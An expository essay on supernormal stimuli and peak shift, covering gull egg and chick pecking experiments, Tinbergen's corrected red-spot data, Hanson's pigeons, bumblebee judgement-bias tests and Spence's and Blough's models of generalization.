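Herring gulls prefer some other eggs to their own. Delius attributes this to a lack of selective pressure to recognise eggs precisely, which some other species do face. Accepting the wrong object does a gull little harm, as the pebbles suggest, but a reed warbler that accepts the wrong egg may raise a cuckoo. Noble and Lehrman's laughing gulls incubated other gulls' eggs without hesitation, even when the researchers replaced very dark eggs with very pale ones.

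Too exact a rule could also lead a herring gull to abandon one of its own eggs, because the last egg in a clutch often looks different from the others. A gull with a looser rule that favours rounded, speckled and fairly large objects would keep that egg. The same rule gives a very high score to a giant green egg, but such an egg, like the extremely blue one for robins, never turns up in a nest.

Predation probably selects against the egg colours that parents prefer. *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull* reports that carrion crows and herring gulls found white eggs more readily than natural ones, which suggests that a plover laying the black-and-white eggs it prefers would lose more of them. A bigger egg presumably takes more of the female's resources to produce. Parents can therefore go on preferring eggs unlike their own indefinitely, as long as they still accept the ones they lay.

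Weak selection explains why a lopsided preference survives, but not why it leans in a particular direction. Delius was surprised that such arbitrary preferences were so definite. The combination of features that works best for retrieval and brooding is largely specific to incubation, and herring gulls respond to other features in other situations, so the preferences don't come from a general liking for green or for large things. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that egg colour preferences arise from contrast with the nest background, which would make the background a kind of S−. That could account for the plovers' liking for white shells with black speckles, but a preference for large eggs needs another explanation, such as a history in which the objects worth rejecting were mostly smaller than eggs.

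## What gull chicks peck at

Herring gulls show a supernormal preference as chicks, long before they have eggs to roll. An adult has a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip of the lower half. A newly hatched chick pecks at the bill, and the parent regurgitates food. *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication* reports that in yellow-legged gulls, a closely related species, the number of pecks is highly correlated with the parents' feeding rate.

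Chicks are also convenient to test because they will peck at a cardboard head that an experimenter moves in front of them, and a chick a few hours old has had little time to learn what a parent looks like. Tinbergen began such experiments in 1947, and he and A. C. Perdeck published their main paper on them in 1950.

### The red patch

Tinbergen made flat gull heads with yellow beaks and gave them patches of different colours, including red, black, blue and white. In the data he first published, in 1948, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at the red one. In the textbook version, however, chicks hatch with a strong preference for red. Macmillan's figure *Releasing a Fixed Action Pattern*, for example, calls the red dot "the critical component" that releases the pecking.

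He came to think his method was at fault, because he had shown the red-patched model much more often than the others and the chicks might have habituated to it. Habituation could reverse the measured preference. Suppose a chick gives the red patch 10 pecks on its first showing and the black patch 8, and gives one peck fewer each time the same model is repeated. If the experimenter shows red eight times and black twice, red averages 6.5 pecks and black 7.5, although the chick prefers red when it has seen both equally often.

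According to John Whitfield's 2009 news report for *Nature*, which Talpa quotes at length in *The red spot*, Tinbergen next compared only red and black, showing them equally often, rather than rerunning the whole experiment. Red drew more pecks. From this result he worked out a correction factor, which lowered the other colours' scores in the original data. He was assuming that the extra showings of red had distorted its standing against blue or white as much as against black. This was a sensible guess, and at first he was open about it. But in *The Study of Instinct* (1951), and again two years later in *The Herring Gull's World*, he presented the adjusted figures as raw data and didn't mention the correction. He also later described an experiment he had never carried out, in which all the models were shown equally often.

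*Taking science on faith* (2009), a blog commentary, says the account changed over ten publications and criticises Tinbergen for explaining away results he didn't like. This limited criticism seems fair, since he could not have known that his correction was right. The commentary also says the chicks preferred every other colour to red, but their preference for the black patch over the red one doesn't support so broad a claim.

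The story came out because Tinbergen left some of his data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. They ended up with Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, recalls that he wondered for some time what to do about the discrepancies, then began to discuss them in his lectures, and that students on one of his courses then suggested repeating the experiment.

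Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment twice in *Tinbergen revisited*, using replicas of the original models. In one experiment, they followed the original design and showed the red-patched model more often than the others. Red was again not the favourite, and the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately. In the other, they showed every model equally often, and the order of preference was the same except that red came first. Tinbergen was therefore right that showing the red model more often had distorted his results, and his corrected figures reasonably matched those from equal presentation. Readers of only the 1951 book could not have known that his results needed checking.

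Contrast with the yellow bill may matter as well as redness, since black also drew a fair number of pecks in the first data. Quine and Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, found that tern chicks likewise pecked more at a beak with a contrasting spot. The chicks pecked more at black-tipped beaks than at plain red ones, even though adults have black-tipped beaks in winter and plain red ones in the breeding season, when they feed chicks.

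Patch size also has an effect, at least up to a point. In *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot*, researchers varied the spot on a dummy head within its natural range, and chicks pecked more at larger spots. They also swapped chicks between nests and found that those reared by mothers with large spots pecked harder, so time with a parent may already alter the response. Ross-Smith tested 38 lesser black-backed gull chicks, whose parents have the same yellow bill and red patch, with spots of three sizes. A 5-millimetre spot drew 15.8 pecks per half-minute, and spots of 10 and 15 millimetres, both within the normal adult range, drew 17.8 each. None of the three differed reliably from the others, and there is no sign that a bigger spot is always better. The spot that drew the most pecks, 18.5 per half-minute, was a small one with a red ring around it, which copied a design that Tinbergen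 and Perdeck had called supernormal. It drew reliably more pecks than the plain small spot and a faded one, but not than the others.

It is uncertain how much chicks need the spot. Ross-Smith made heads with the spot missing, or with the spot and the red corner of the mouth swapped, and chicks pecked at these about as much as at a normal head. Only nine chicks took part, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. Even so, the result casts some doubt on calling the spot "the critical component".

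### The striped rod

Tinbergen and Perdeck also found models that drew more pecks than a normal head. One was a long, narrow bill, and the most effective was a long, thin red rod with no head and three white rings near its pointed tip. They did not test the difference statistically, and their chicks came from wild nests, where some had seen their parents and might already have eaten.

Ross-Smith avoided both problems by taking lesser black-backed gull eggs that were about to hatch from a colony on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel, and hatching them in an incubator. She put each chick alone in a small round arena, moved a stimulus back and forth about 2 centimetres in front of it, and counted pecks for 30 seconds from the first one. In the main test, 31 chicks each saw three stimuli in random order:

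| Stimulus | Mean pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Red rod, 3 mm thick, with three white stripes | 21.7 |
| Flat head in profile | 17.1 |
| Flat head seen from below | 16.2 |

The rod drew about a quarter more pecks than the profile. Strictly, a supernormal stimulus has to draw a stronger response than the natural object, which here is a real gull's head. The cardboard profile is a fair stand-in for one, since in another of Ross-Smith's tests 20 chicks averaged 17.3 pecks at the profile and 17.1 at the head of a dead adult. Heavier chicks, which were probably older, pecked more at the real head and less at the flat one. No adult gull has a bill like the rod, so the rod meets the definition more clearly than the beer bottles did.

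The third stimulus tested Tinbergen and Perdeck's own explanation. They noted that a chick crouching in the nest may first see its parent's bill from underneath, where the bill looks narrow and the red patch looks like a long thin mark, so the rod might exaggerate the chick's first sight of a parent. If so, the view from below should draw more pecks than the profile, and the rod more still. The view from below drew 0.9 fewer pecks than the profile, with a standard error of about 1, so it could have a true advantage of perhaps one peck, compared with the rod's lead of 4.6 over the profile.

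The account has other difficulties. If the preference were useful only at the very first feed, as Tinbergen and Perdeck thought, it should fade afterward. But Ross-Smith's chicks pecked more as they got older over the first two days, and the increase was steeper for the rod than for either head. The white stripes have no counterpart on the underside of a bill, and Tinbergen and Perdeck's only explanation was that they added contrast. Chicks of black-headed, laughing and ring-billed gulls also show supernormal pecking, though their parents have no red spot.

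One result hints that the angle matters. When chicks pecked at the profile, 19% of their pecks missed the red spot, mostly because they went for the eye. With the view from below, only 11% missed. Perhaps chicks aim better when they see the bill from underneath. A flat card may also be a poor imitation of a real bill overhead, and a better model might do better. But the rod is supernormal because of the number of pecks it draws, which is separate from how well chicks aim.

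### Taking the rod apart

The rod differs from a normal bill in being striped, red all over, long and thin. Ross-Smith gave 22 chicks a plain head, the rod, and four heads that each had one of these features. The plain head drew 10.4 pecks and the rod drew 20.9. Adding only stripes to the plain head raised its count to 17.1, and making only the bill red raised it to 13.9, while a bill of double length drew 11.1 and a thin one 10.5. Most of the effect therefore comes from the stripes, followed by red. The rod's shape, the part that the view from below could have explained, does almost nothing by itself. The gain from red alone was not statistically reliable, but the features ranked in the same order in a second test.

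If the effects of the features add, as in the stimulus summation of the gull eggs, the four separate gains should sum to the rod's advantage over the plain head. The gains sum to 10.95 pecks, and the rod's advantage was 10.50.

This match is striking, but it is probably luck. The sum uses the plain head's score four times, so any error in that score counts repeatedly. If the errors in the six means are independent, Ross-Smith's standard error of 1.44 for the difference between any two models implies a standard error of almost 4 pecks for the gap between the two totals. A rule in which the features strengthened or weakened one another by several pecks could have produced the same data. The rod also lacks a head and an eye, so the sum works only if removing them does not reduce pecking.

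Ross-Smith then worked in the opposite direction. Another 22 chicks saw the plain head, the rod, and four heads that each had three of the features and lacked the fourth. She concluded that summation did not show up in reverse, and that once a stimulus has enough of the features, chicks respond at nearly their maximum rate whatever else it has. It is worth comparing the scores with what the adding test predicts. For instance, a long, thin, red bill without stripes should get the plain head's 10.4 plus the gains for length, thinness and red. (For the plain head and the rod, the prediction is just the score from the adding test.)

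| Model | Predicted from the adding test | Observed in the removal test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain head | 10.4 | 20.1 |
| All features except stripes | 14.7 | 14.1 |
| All except red | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| All except length | 20.7 | 18.9 |
| All except thinness | 21.3 | 22.3 |
| Striped rod | 20.9 | 22.0 |

Five of the six rows agree to within two pecks. The exception is the plain head, which drew twice as many pecks as in the first test and more than a long, thin, red bill without stripes. This is why the removals do not mirror the additions. The losses from the four separate removals add up to about 15 pecks, but the rod led the plain head by only 1.9.

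Ross-Smith suggests that seeing so many attractive models raised the chicks' general motivation, so they pecked more at the plain head too. But that should also have raised pecking at the stripeless bill, which stayed at 14, far below any ceiling. Novelty is another possibility. The plain head was the odd one out among these models, and chicks in the removal test pecked less as the trials went on, so a model that looked different may have revived their pecking. There is no way to tell from these data. A cleaner experiment would use all sixteen combinations of the four features and show each chick only one, but it would need many chicks.

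The preferences also have limits. Ross-Smith painted knitting needles of different thicknesses as rods, and chicks pecked most at those 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick and less at those 1 or 12 millimetres thick. On flat strips of red card, white stripes worked best when they were 2 or 3 millimetres wide, but a strip with stripes along its whole length did about as well as one with three. When ten chicks were shown a striped strip and a plain one side by side, the striped one got nearly all the pecks, for example 16.3 against 1.4. The margin was far smaller when chicks saw the models one at a time, so side-by-side tests show which stimulus chicks prefer but can exaggerate how strongly they prefer it.

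### Laughing gulls

Laughing gulls are a useful comparison because the adults have no spot on the bill. Hailman, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (1962), describes tests of cardboard heads on chicks from a North Carolina colony. A long, thin bill drew 20.7 pecks a minute and a normal one drew 26.8, although with nine chicks the difference could be chance. Tinbergen and Perdeck's herring gull chicks had pecked more at the long, thin bill. Hailman was still sympathetic to the idea that chicks see a narrow bill when they stand beneath the parent, and thought it might explain why such an odd shape worked as well as it did.

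Adding the separate effects of features did not predict pecking well here either. A bill without a head drew 7.1 pecks a minute and a head without a bill drew 1.1, but the two together drew 19.2. Head and bill strengthened each other's effect, much as the size of a thrush's head mattered only in relation to its body. Some of Hailman's chicks were already growing flight feathers, so they had long seen complete parents and may have learned to expect a head and bill together. Ross-Smith cites later experiments on young laughing gulls and American herring gulls in which the effects of the parts did add up.

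The chicks pecked at Hailman's model of a herring gull's head 5.9 times a minute, compared with 23.3 for a model of their own species. Some of the pecks at the herring gull model went to the red spot on its bill, whereas the chicks aimed at the tip of their own species' bill.

### What the chicks might be responding to

Ross-Smith favours an explanation based on food. Many gulls change their diet when their eggs hatch and bring the chicks soft food such as worms and small fish. On Flat Holm this includes reddish, segmented ragworms. A chick that recognised such food at once would get to it before its siblings, and a thin red rod with pale rings looks something like a worm.

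She tested this by offering more than 60 chicks pairs of food items: chicken breast with and without red stripes, ridged and smooth pasta, and earthworm and plain chicken. Of 180 first pecks, 119 went to the striped or segmented item. The stripes on the pasta were only a matter of texture. In another test, chicks pecked most at discs of chicken the size of a parent's bill spot, but they ate 71% of the worms they pecked and only 39% of the discs. An earlier study that Ross-Smith cites found that chicks peep at model heads but peck vigorously at rods while staying fairly quiet, as though feeding rather than begging.

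There is evidence against the idea too. These chicks came from nests, so their parents may already have fed them worms. (Early meals need not shape every such preference. *Early-life diet does not affect preference for fish in herring gulls* found no such effect.) Only 16 of 34 chicks ate even a short piece of spaghetti, which is about as thin as the rod, while nearly all ate macaroni and pasta hoops. Worms have many segments, yet chicks did not prefer many stripes to three. Ross-Smith replies that regurgitated food arrives in a heap, where a chick would see only a few segments at a time. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test.

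If a chick pecks at the rod as food, the natural object to compare it with is a worm rather than a bill, but none of Ross-Smith's experiments tested the rod against a worm. A rod that draws more pecks than a bill might draw fewer than a worm, and it would then be a decent imitation worm rather than a supernormal stimulus.

The preference may also be older than the red spot, which probably evolved only once, in the group of large white-headed gulls that includes the herring gull. Supernormal pecking also occurs in gulls without the spot, and laughing gull chicks peck at a spot even though their own parents lack one. These findings suggest that the preference came first and that bills evolved to suit it. Its original function is unclear, but a preference for red, striped things could have evolved because it helped chicks find worms.

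The chicks' response to the rod may also have no function. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, who uses the rod in a theory of art, regards the response as an accident of how their nervous system is wired. The best support for this comes from work on plain colours. Delius and Thompson, in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks* (1970), let chicks one to three days old approach either of two glowing panels. In the first experiment the chicks chose red over green in 69% to 81% of trials, and dimming the red light tenfold made no reliable difference. Green's appeal depended on brightness and was lowest at middling levels. Earlier work by Thompson found that chicks are drawn most to red and blue, though no herring gull has a blue bill. Delius and Thompson called the function of the blue preference "mysterious", and noted that it might even be harmful to chicks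 on a cliff above the sea.

Delius and Thompson proposed a mechanism that could produce such a preference even if the chicks had no blue object to prefer. In their model, the eye's red and blue channels connect strongly to the pecking response and the green channel connects weakly. The red channel reaches its maximum even in dim light, so brightness hardly affects it, while the receptors that work in low light suppress the green channel. The model fits the data, but they devised it to do so and lacked the measurements to make it quantitative. They still believed that the colour preferences must be adaptive in some way.

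Ross-Smith suggests comparing many gull species. If they all respond to the rod in the same way, that would favour an accident of neural wiring, and if they differ, selection has probably shaped their responses. The result might be hard to interpret, because a shared preference could equally come from the worms and fish that so many gull chicks eat. Existing comparisons already show differences. Laughing gull chicks favour rods about 9 millimetres thick, at least twice the best thickness for lesser black-backs, and the chicks of Sandwich terns, which have black beaks with yellow tips, prefer black. So one accident common to the whole family can't explain everything. Food is the best available explanation for the stripes, which account for most of the rod's effect, but it doesn't explain the response to blue.

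Ross-Smith argues that adult gulls haven't evolved the white stripes chicks like so much because a bill can be too attractive. Pecking uses energy, and a chick has to stop pecking at the bill in order to eat. Mates also respond to the red spot. In *Families on the spot* (2009), researchers enlarged the spot on one member of yellow-legged gull pairs, and the bird's partner doubled its feeding effort. The red comes from pigments in a gull's food, so the spot can show a mate its owner's condition, which a white stripe probably could not.

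Experience soon changes whatever preferences the chicks hatch with. Chicks fed for several days from a model they initially found less attractive can come to peck at it most, and a black-headed gull chick reared by kittiwakes shared the preferences of kittiwake chicks by its third day. Pecking at the rod seems less affected by experience. In one of Ross-Smith's tests on chicks from wild nests, heavier chicks, which had probably seen more of their parents, pecked less at cardboard heads, but she found no such decline for rods.

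## Peak shift and the experiments that show it

Nobody knows exactly which objects shaped a gull chick's preference for red and for stripes. When a pigeon learns to peck at coloured lights in a laboratory, however, experimenters know which colours they used to train it. Such pigeons can end up pecking most at a colour that never brought food. Collins, in *Generalization and decision theory*, credits H. M. Hanson with naming this effect the *peak shift*.

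The definition requires S+ and S− to lie on the same dimension, such as wavelength. A peak shift has occurred when the strongest response is to a stimulus on the side of S+ away from S−. If S− has a longer wavelength than S+, for example, the response must peak at a wavelength shorter than that of S+. To detect a peak shift, an experimenter has to test stimuli on the side of S+ away from S−, as well as those between S+ and S−.

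### Curves that look alike

The simplest case has no S−. *A step to the left and a jump to the right* describes how Guttman and Kalish, in 1956, rewarded pigeons for pecking a key lit at 550 nanometres, a yellowish green. They then lit the key with 11 wavelengths from 490 to 610 nanometres in random order. Pecking followed a roughly bell-shaped curve centred on 550, an example of simple generalization.

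Adding an S− can change the curve in several ways, which the invented peck counts below distinguish. S+ is at 550 nanometres and S−, when present, is at 570.

| Effect | 530 | 540 | 550 | 560 | 570 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple generalization | 30 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Behavioural contrast alone | 45 | 90 | 150 | 90 | 45 |
| Area shift | 50 | 80 | 100 | 30 | 5 |
| Peak shift | 60 | 120 | 100 | 30 | 5 |

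*Behavioural contrast* is a rise in responding to S+ once responses to S− stop bringing food. On its own, it makes the curve taller without moving its peak. In an *area shift*, more of the responding falls on the side of S+ away from S−, but S+ still draws the most responses. Another colour draws more responses than S+ only in the last row.

Some researchers summarise a curve by its mean position, weighting each stimulus by the responses it drew. The mean is 550 in the top two rows, 544.7 for the area shift and 543.7 for the peak shift. Because the mean moves in both kinds of shift, a displaced mean can't show that the peak has moved.

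The effects can also occur separately in real birds. In *The post-discrimination gradient as a function of discrimination training*, Gray (1970) rewarded pigeons for pecking at a vertical line but not at a line tilted by 30, 45 or 60 degrees. The birds showed behavioural contrast, but none of them showed a peak shift. In one of H. S. Terrace's experiments, 60 sessions of training removed the peak shift from pigeons' response curves but left the curves lopsided.

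### Hanson's pigeons

Hanson published the classic demonstration of peak shift in 1959. All his pigeons earned food by pecking at a light of 550 nanometres (the S+). Four groups, 24 birds in all, also saw an unrewarded light (the S−) at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres, depending on the group. A control group saw only the S+. He then tested the birds with 13 colours.

The control birds pecked most at 550 nm, as Guttman and Kalish's birds had. Of the 24 birds that were trained with an S−, 21 pecked most at a shorter wavelength. Their curves were also steeper on the side of S−, so there was an area shift as well as a peak shift.

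Accounts differ on whether the shift grew as S− came closer to S+. Hanson thought that it did, and both *A step to the left and a jump to the right* and Ghirlanda and Enquist agree. Gray objects that the average curve of every trained group peaked at 540 nanometres, a shift of 10 nanometres whether S− was 5 or 40 nanometres from S+. The spacing of the test colours may explain some of the disagreement. Hanson did not test 555 nanometres, though one group had trained with it, so his test colours were probably about 10 nanometres apart in that region. True peaks at 536 and 544 would then both have appeared at 540.

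Peaks can fall between the colours Hanson tested. Stevenson (1966) trained pigeons with S+ at 550 nm and S− at 574 nm and found the most pecking at 538 and 544 nm. Hanson's evidence for the direction of the shift is therefore strong, but his evidence that the shift grew as S− came closer to S+ is weaker. Confirming that growth would require test colours a few nanometres apart. Hanson had also expected the peaks to get lower as S− came closer, but they did not.

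According to Livesey and McLaren (2009), Hanson's birds with S− at 560 strongly preferred 540 to 550, but pecked much less at 530 and shorter wavelengths. Their preference shifted only slightly away from S−, unlike that of the butterflies, which preferred ever faster flutter.

A pigeon can have a higher average pecking rate without pecking in a faster rhythm. Collins recorded the intervals between pecks and found that birds kept much the same rhythm whatever colour was on the key. A colour next to S+ drew more pecks because the birds spent more of the time pecking in their usual S+ rhythm. The height of a curve may thus measure how often an animal treats a stimulus as rewarded, which is similar to how signal detection theory describes a gull that accepts some pebbles.

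### The mirror effect around S−

If S− pushes the highest point of the curve away, S+ might push the lowest point away in the other direction. A pigeon would then peck least at a colour beyond S−, and slightly more at S− itself. This is hard to see in Hanson's data because his birds hardly pecked at S−. Suppose the tendency to peck is −4 at S− and −6 at a colour beyond it. A bird can't peck fewer than zero times, so both colours get zero pecks.

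Guttman avoided this problem in 1965 by first rewarding six pigeons for pecking at 19 colours, spaced 5 nanometres apart from 510 to 600, to raise their responding to all of them. In the invented example, adding 10 to every tendency would turn −4 and −6 into 6 and 4 pecks, making the difference visible. He then trained the birds to discriminate between 550 and 560 nanometres. Four birds had 550 as S+ and 560 as S−, and the other two had the reverse.

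The average curve had a peak displaced to one side and a trough displaced to the other. Ghirlanda and Enquist consider the mirror effect clear, though some responding was still too low to measure the trough well. They report that Stevenson obtained similar results with a slightly different procedure. They also suggest letting the bird choose between S− and a colour beyond it, a test that needs no extra training. A bird that shows the mirror effect should choose S−, even though it has learned that S− is not rewarded.

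### Rats, people and bees

*A step to the left and a jump to the right* lists peak shift in goldfish, chickens, guinea pigs, horses and monkeys as well as pigeons, rats and humans. The stimulus dimension matters more than the species. Huff, Sherman and Cohn trained two groups of rats with noise at 78 and 87 decibels, rewarding one group at the louder level and the other at the quieter one. In both groups, as re-plotted by Ghirlanda and Enquist, responding rose from the unrewarded level to the rewarded one and kept rising beyond it. Rats rewarded for the quieter noise therefore responded more to even quieter noises, which rules out the explanation that loud noise excites rats. These curves have no peak to shift, because intensity changes how much stimulation the animal receives. Ghirlanda and Enquist treat the result as an open-ended version of peak shift.

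In people the effect depends heavily on the test. Wisniewski, Church and Mercado reported shifts with complex sounds in 2009, and the experiments in *A step to the left and a jump to the right* used durations and line angles. In one of these, 24 students saw a blue square for one of 11 durations between 252 and 1,554 milliseconds and pressed a button when they recognised the duration they had learned. They had 32 training trials with feedback, half with S+ and half with S−, and then 66 test trials without feedback.

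With the eighth duration as S+ and the tenth as S−, the students' responses averaged 6.75 on the scale of 11, a shift away from S−. With the roles reversed, they averaged 9.09, a shift from S+ towards S−. Both shifts were towards the middle of the test range.

Part of this could come from the measure. When S+ is the tenth of 11 stimuli, nine are below it and one is above, so even a symmetrical curve around S+ would have a mean below 10. But in an earlier experiment by Bizo and McMahon, the peak itself shifted toward S−. S+ was the second of 11 durations and S− the fourth, and responding peaked between the two. Reversing the roles of the same pair gave an ordinary peak shift. One explanation is that people judge each stimulus against the average of those they have met so far, and a test with most of its stimuli on one side of the training pair moves that average.

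In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, Strang and Muth (2023) found a weak peak shift in bumblebees. They used six colours, A to F, running from green to blue in steps that look roughly equal to a bee. Bees found sugar water in artificial flowers of colour C and plain water in those of colour F, and training continued until 8 of a bee's first 10 choices in a trial were correct. The researchers then offered each bee 24 flowers without sugar, four of each colour, and counted its first 20 choices.

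Bees that went straight from training to this test, after a two-minute wait, visited B about as often as C. B lies beyond S+ on the side away from S−, so the curve was skewed in the expected direction. By the strict definition, though, B and C roughly tied for the highest point, and a preference for B over C would have been better evidence.

In a second experiment, bees trained with C alone showed no lean away from F, although they also learned less well. In a third, S− was still F but S+ was D, one step closer to F. Hanson's rule predicts a larger shift in this case, but the bees still visited D most, with about 3 more visits than C and 4.6 more than E. They therefore showed an area shift without a peak shift. Strang and Muth suggest that the harder discrimination narrowed the bees' gradients until they no longer overlapped enough to move the peak.

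### When peak shift fails or fades

Peak shift requires an S− that affects responding more on one side of S+ than on the other. Silence does not do this because it is equally unlike every tone, and pigeons that learned to respond to a tone but not to silence responded most to that tone. Placing an S− on each side of S+ should not move the peak either, because the two effects cancel. *When time matters* reports that people trained with such a pair showed no shift. An S− on the same dimension but far from S+ should also have little effect, but it is unclear how far away it must be, since Hanson's birds still showed a shift with an S− 40 nanometres away.

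The way an animal learns the discrimination matters as well. Gray reviews several experiments on pigeons that bear on this:

- Terrace introduced S− for two seconds at a time and lengthened it gradually, so the birds made few or no mistakes. They showed no peak shift.
- In a later experiment by Terrace, all four birds showed the shift after 30 sessions of ordinary training, two after 45 and one after 60.
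- W. K. Honig showed S+ and S− side by side instead of one after the other, and found no shift.
- M. Yarczower and colleagues arranged the rewards so that birds pecked at similar rates at both stimuli, although the rewards still differed. The shift disappeared. When they equalised the rewards and kept the pecking rates different, it came back.

Most of these results make sense if the shift depends on the animal having to hold back a response to S−. Birds that never pecked at S− did not have to hold back, and neither did birds that pecked at it as often as at S+. The fading of the shift after long training is harder to explain this way, unless a well-practised bird no longer needs to hold back.

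The stimulus dimension can also affect whether a peak shift appears. Three earlier attempts with tilted lines, by Gray and others at Windsor, had found no shift. One of the researchers blamed the lack of separate practice with S+ before S− appeared, so Gray included that practice, but still found no shift. Other laboratories had succeeded with tilted lines, and Gray suspected that failures were seldom published. But Gray's test lines were 15 degrees apart, so a peak that had moved by less than about 7 degrees would still have appeared at vertical.

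Sorting stimuli into categories can eliminate peak shift. Spetch and Cheng trained pigeons with two durations, and the birds responded at a high rate to every duration on the S+ side and at a low rate to every duration on the S− side. In *A step to the left and a jump to the right*, students learned a line at 55 degrees as S+ and one at 65 degrees as S−. Their responses had a mean of 6.62 on a scale where S+ was stimulus 8. A new group of 24 had the same training and lopsided test, but the experimenters told them to think of the line as a clock hand and name the time, and their mean was 7.87. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* describes another departure from peak shift, in which people who learn a rule such as "the darker one" do best at the far end of the range.

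### Mistaking a changed curve for a change of mood

Animal welfare researchers use discrimination training to measure mood. In a *judgement-bias test*, an animal learns that one stimulus predicts something good and another predicts something worse or nothing. After the animal has a pleasant or unpleasant experience, researchers present stimuli that lie between the two trained ones. Animals that treat these ambiguous stimuli like S+ count as optimistic, and those that treat them like S− as pessimistic. Strang and Muth cite a count of 71 such studies in 22 species.

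Because the training uses S+ and S− on one dimension, it can also produce a peak shift. This can mislead researchers comparing treated and untreated animals only if the treatment changes the size of the shift. If a treatment moves the peak back towards S+, animals will respond more to the stimuli between S+ and S−, and the researcher will score them as optimistic.

Strang and Muth found this pattern. They fed half of their bees a drop of strong sugar water during the two-minute wait before the test. In the first experiment, the fed bees made on average about 1.6 more of their first 20 visits to D, which lies between S+ and S−, than the other bees did. More visits to D are the usual sign of optimism. But the fed bees also made about 1.5 fewer visits to B, and a bee that had become more optimistic about flowers in general should not have lost interest in a colour so similar to the rewarded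 one.

In the other two experiments, where there was no peak shift, the drop of sugar made no difference. This supports their explanation, but not conclusively. Each group had about 16 bees, the decrease in visits to B just missed statistical significance, and the bees in the second experiment had learned too little for a strong comparison. The results also do not exclude a change of mood, which might affect behaviour by changing the curve.

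Hunger can also make test results misleading. Hungry pigeons have broader generalization gradients, so they respond more to stimuli on both sides of S+. Strang and Muth suggest that this effect of hunger may explain why chronically underfed sheep looked optimistic in one test and dogs that had just eaten looked pessimistic in another.

Roelofs, Boleij and colleagues (2016), in *Making Decisions under Ambiguity*, recommend testing stimuli outside the range between S+ and S−. A broader curve raises responses on both sides of S+, whereas a curve that has moved towards S− raises them on the S− side and lowers them on the other. An experimenter who tests only the stimuli in between can't tell the two apart. They also warn that in tests where the animal simply holds back from S−, it responds too little on that side to reveal any shift. Guttman solved this problem by first rewarding responses to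 19 colours.

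## Why peak shift happens

Hanson's pigeons never earned food at a wavelength shorter than 550 nanometres, yet most of those trained with an S− pecked most often at such a wavelength. Theories of peak shift differ on whether the birds learned about each stimulus separately or about the relation between the two, and on whether the shift is a side effect of learning or a sensible choice.

### Subtracting one curve from another

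The oldest explanation predates Hanson's experiment by two decades. In 1937 the psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed that rewarding S+ creates a tendency to respond, strongest at S+ and weaker for stimuli on either side. Withholding reward at S− creates a similar tendency to hold back, centred on S−. The animal's response to any stimulus is the first tendency minus the second, an account now called *gradient interaction*. If both curves are bell-shaped with width w, and the S− curve is h times as high as the S+ curve, then

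response(x) = exp[−(x − S+)² / 2w²] − h · exp[−(x − S−)² / 2w²]

Suppose w is 15 nanometres, h is 1, S+ is 550 and S− is 560. The response is 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20 at 550 and 0.80 − 0.41 = 0.39 at 540. It is higher at 540 because moving there from 550 lowers the S+ curve by 0.20 but the S− curve by 0.39. At 530 the response falls to 0.28. The table gives the peaks for Hanson's four values of S−, taking the peak without any S− as 1.

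| S− (nm) | Peak if h = 1 (nm) | Height of that peak | Peak if h = 0.5 (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 555 | 537.4 | 0.20 | 546.2 |
| 560 | 539.7 | 0.39 | 545.2 |
| 570 | 543.8 | 0.70 | 546.5 |
| 590 | 549.0 | 0.97 | 549.5 |

When the S+ and S− curves are equal, the peak moves further as S− approaches S+, which is the pattern Hanson thought he had found. When the S− curve is halved, the largest shift comes from an S− at 560 nanometres, and every shift is smaller than 5 nanometres. If S− is very close to S+, the original curves nearly coincide, so subtracting the halved S− curve leaves a smaller copy of the S+ curve with its peak in almost the same place. Spence's theory does not specify h, the relative height of the S− curve, so it predicts the direction of the shift but not how its size depends on the distance between S+ and S−.

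The width is also a problem if Gray is right that all four of Hanson's groups peaked at 540, because no single width fits both the group with S− at 590 and the group with S− at 555 well. A width of 15 puts the peak for the 590 group at 549, which would have shown up as 550. A width of about 21 moves that peak to 545, just close enough to be mistaken for 540, but it also moves the peak for the 555 group to 531.

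In Spence's theory, subtraction can only remove responses, so no colour should draw more pecks after discrimination training than it would have drawn without an S−. Behavioural contrast contradicts this. The peak heights in the table also fall steeply as S− approaches S+, as Hanson expected, but his birds' peaks did not. Multiplying the whole curve by some factor would raise the peak without moving it, but the theory doesn't explain why the curve should be multiplied.

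Training with several rewarded colours exposes another weakness in simply adding response curves. Ghirlanda and Enquist describe an experiment in which H. I. Kalish and Guttman rewarded pigeons at two wavelengths. When these were 10 nanometres apart, responses peaked between them, as adding two curves predicts. But adding two curves of width 15 nanometres also predicts almost twice as much pecking at the midpoint, and the actual increase was slight. When the wavelengths were 30 nanometres apart, responses had two separate peaks, whereas the sum has one flat top. Narrower curves would produce two peaks, but they would also reduce the peak shift. Results from training with three rewarded colours also contradicted simple addition.

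Responses to intensity are even harder for the theory to explain. Bell curves fall to zero on both sides, so adding or subtracting a few of them can't produce a curve that rises indefinitely, as rats' responses to noise seemed to do.

### Elements and error correction

D. S. Blough's 1975 model replaces the two curves with a large number of small elements. Each element responds most to one colour and less to its neighbours, so similar colours activate many of the same elements. Each element also has a weight, and the animal's expectation of food is the sum of the weights of the active elements, each multiplied by its activity. After every trial the weights change according to

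change in weight = learning rate × activity × (reward − total expectation)

Suppose a bird has learned that S+ brings food. When S− first appears, it activates many of the same elements, so the bird expects food and gets none. The weights of those elements fall. S+ now produces too little expectation, so the next S+ trial raises the weights of the S+ elements. The elements on the side of S+ away from S− gain weight on S+ trials and lose little on S− trials. A colour slightly beyond S+ activates those elements more than S+ does, so it produces a higher expectation of food.

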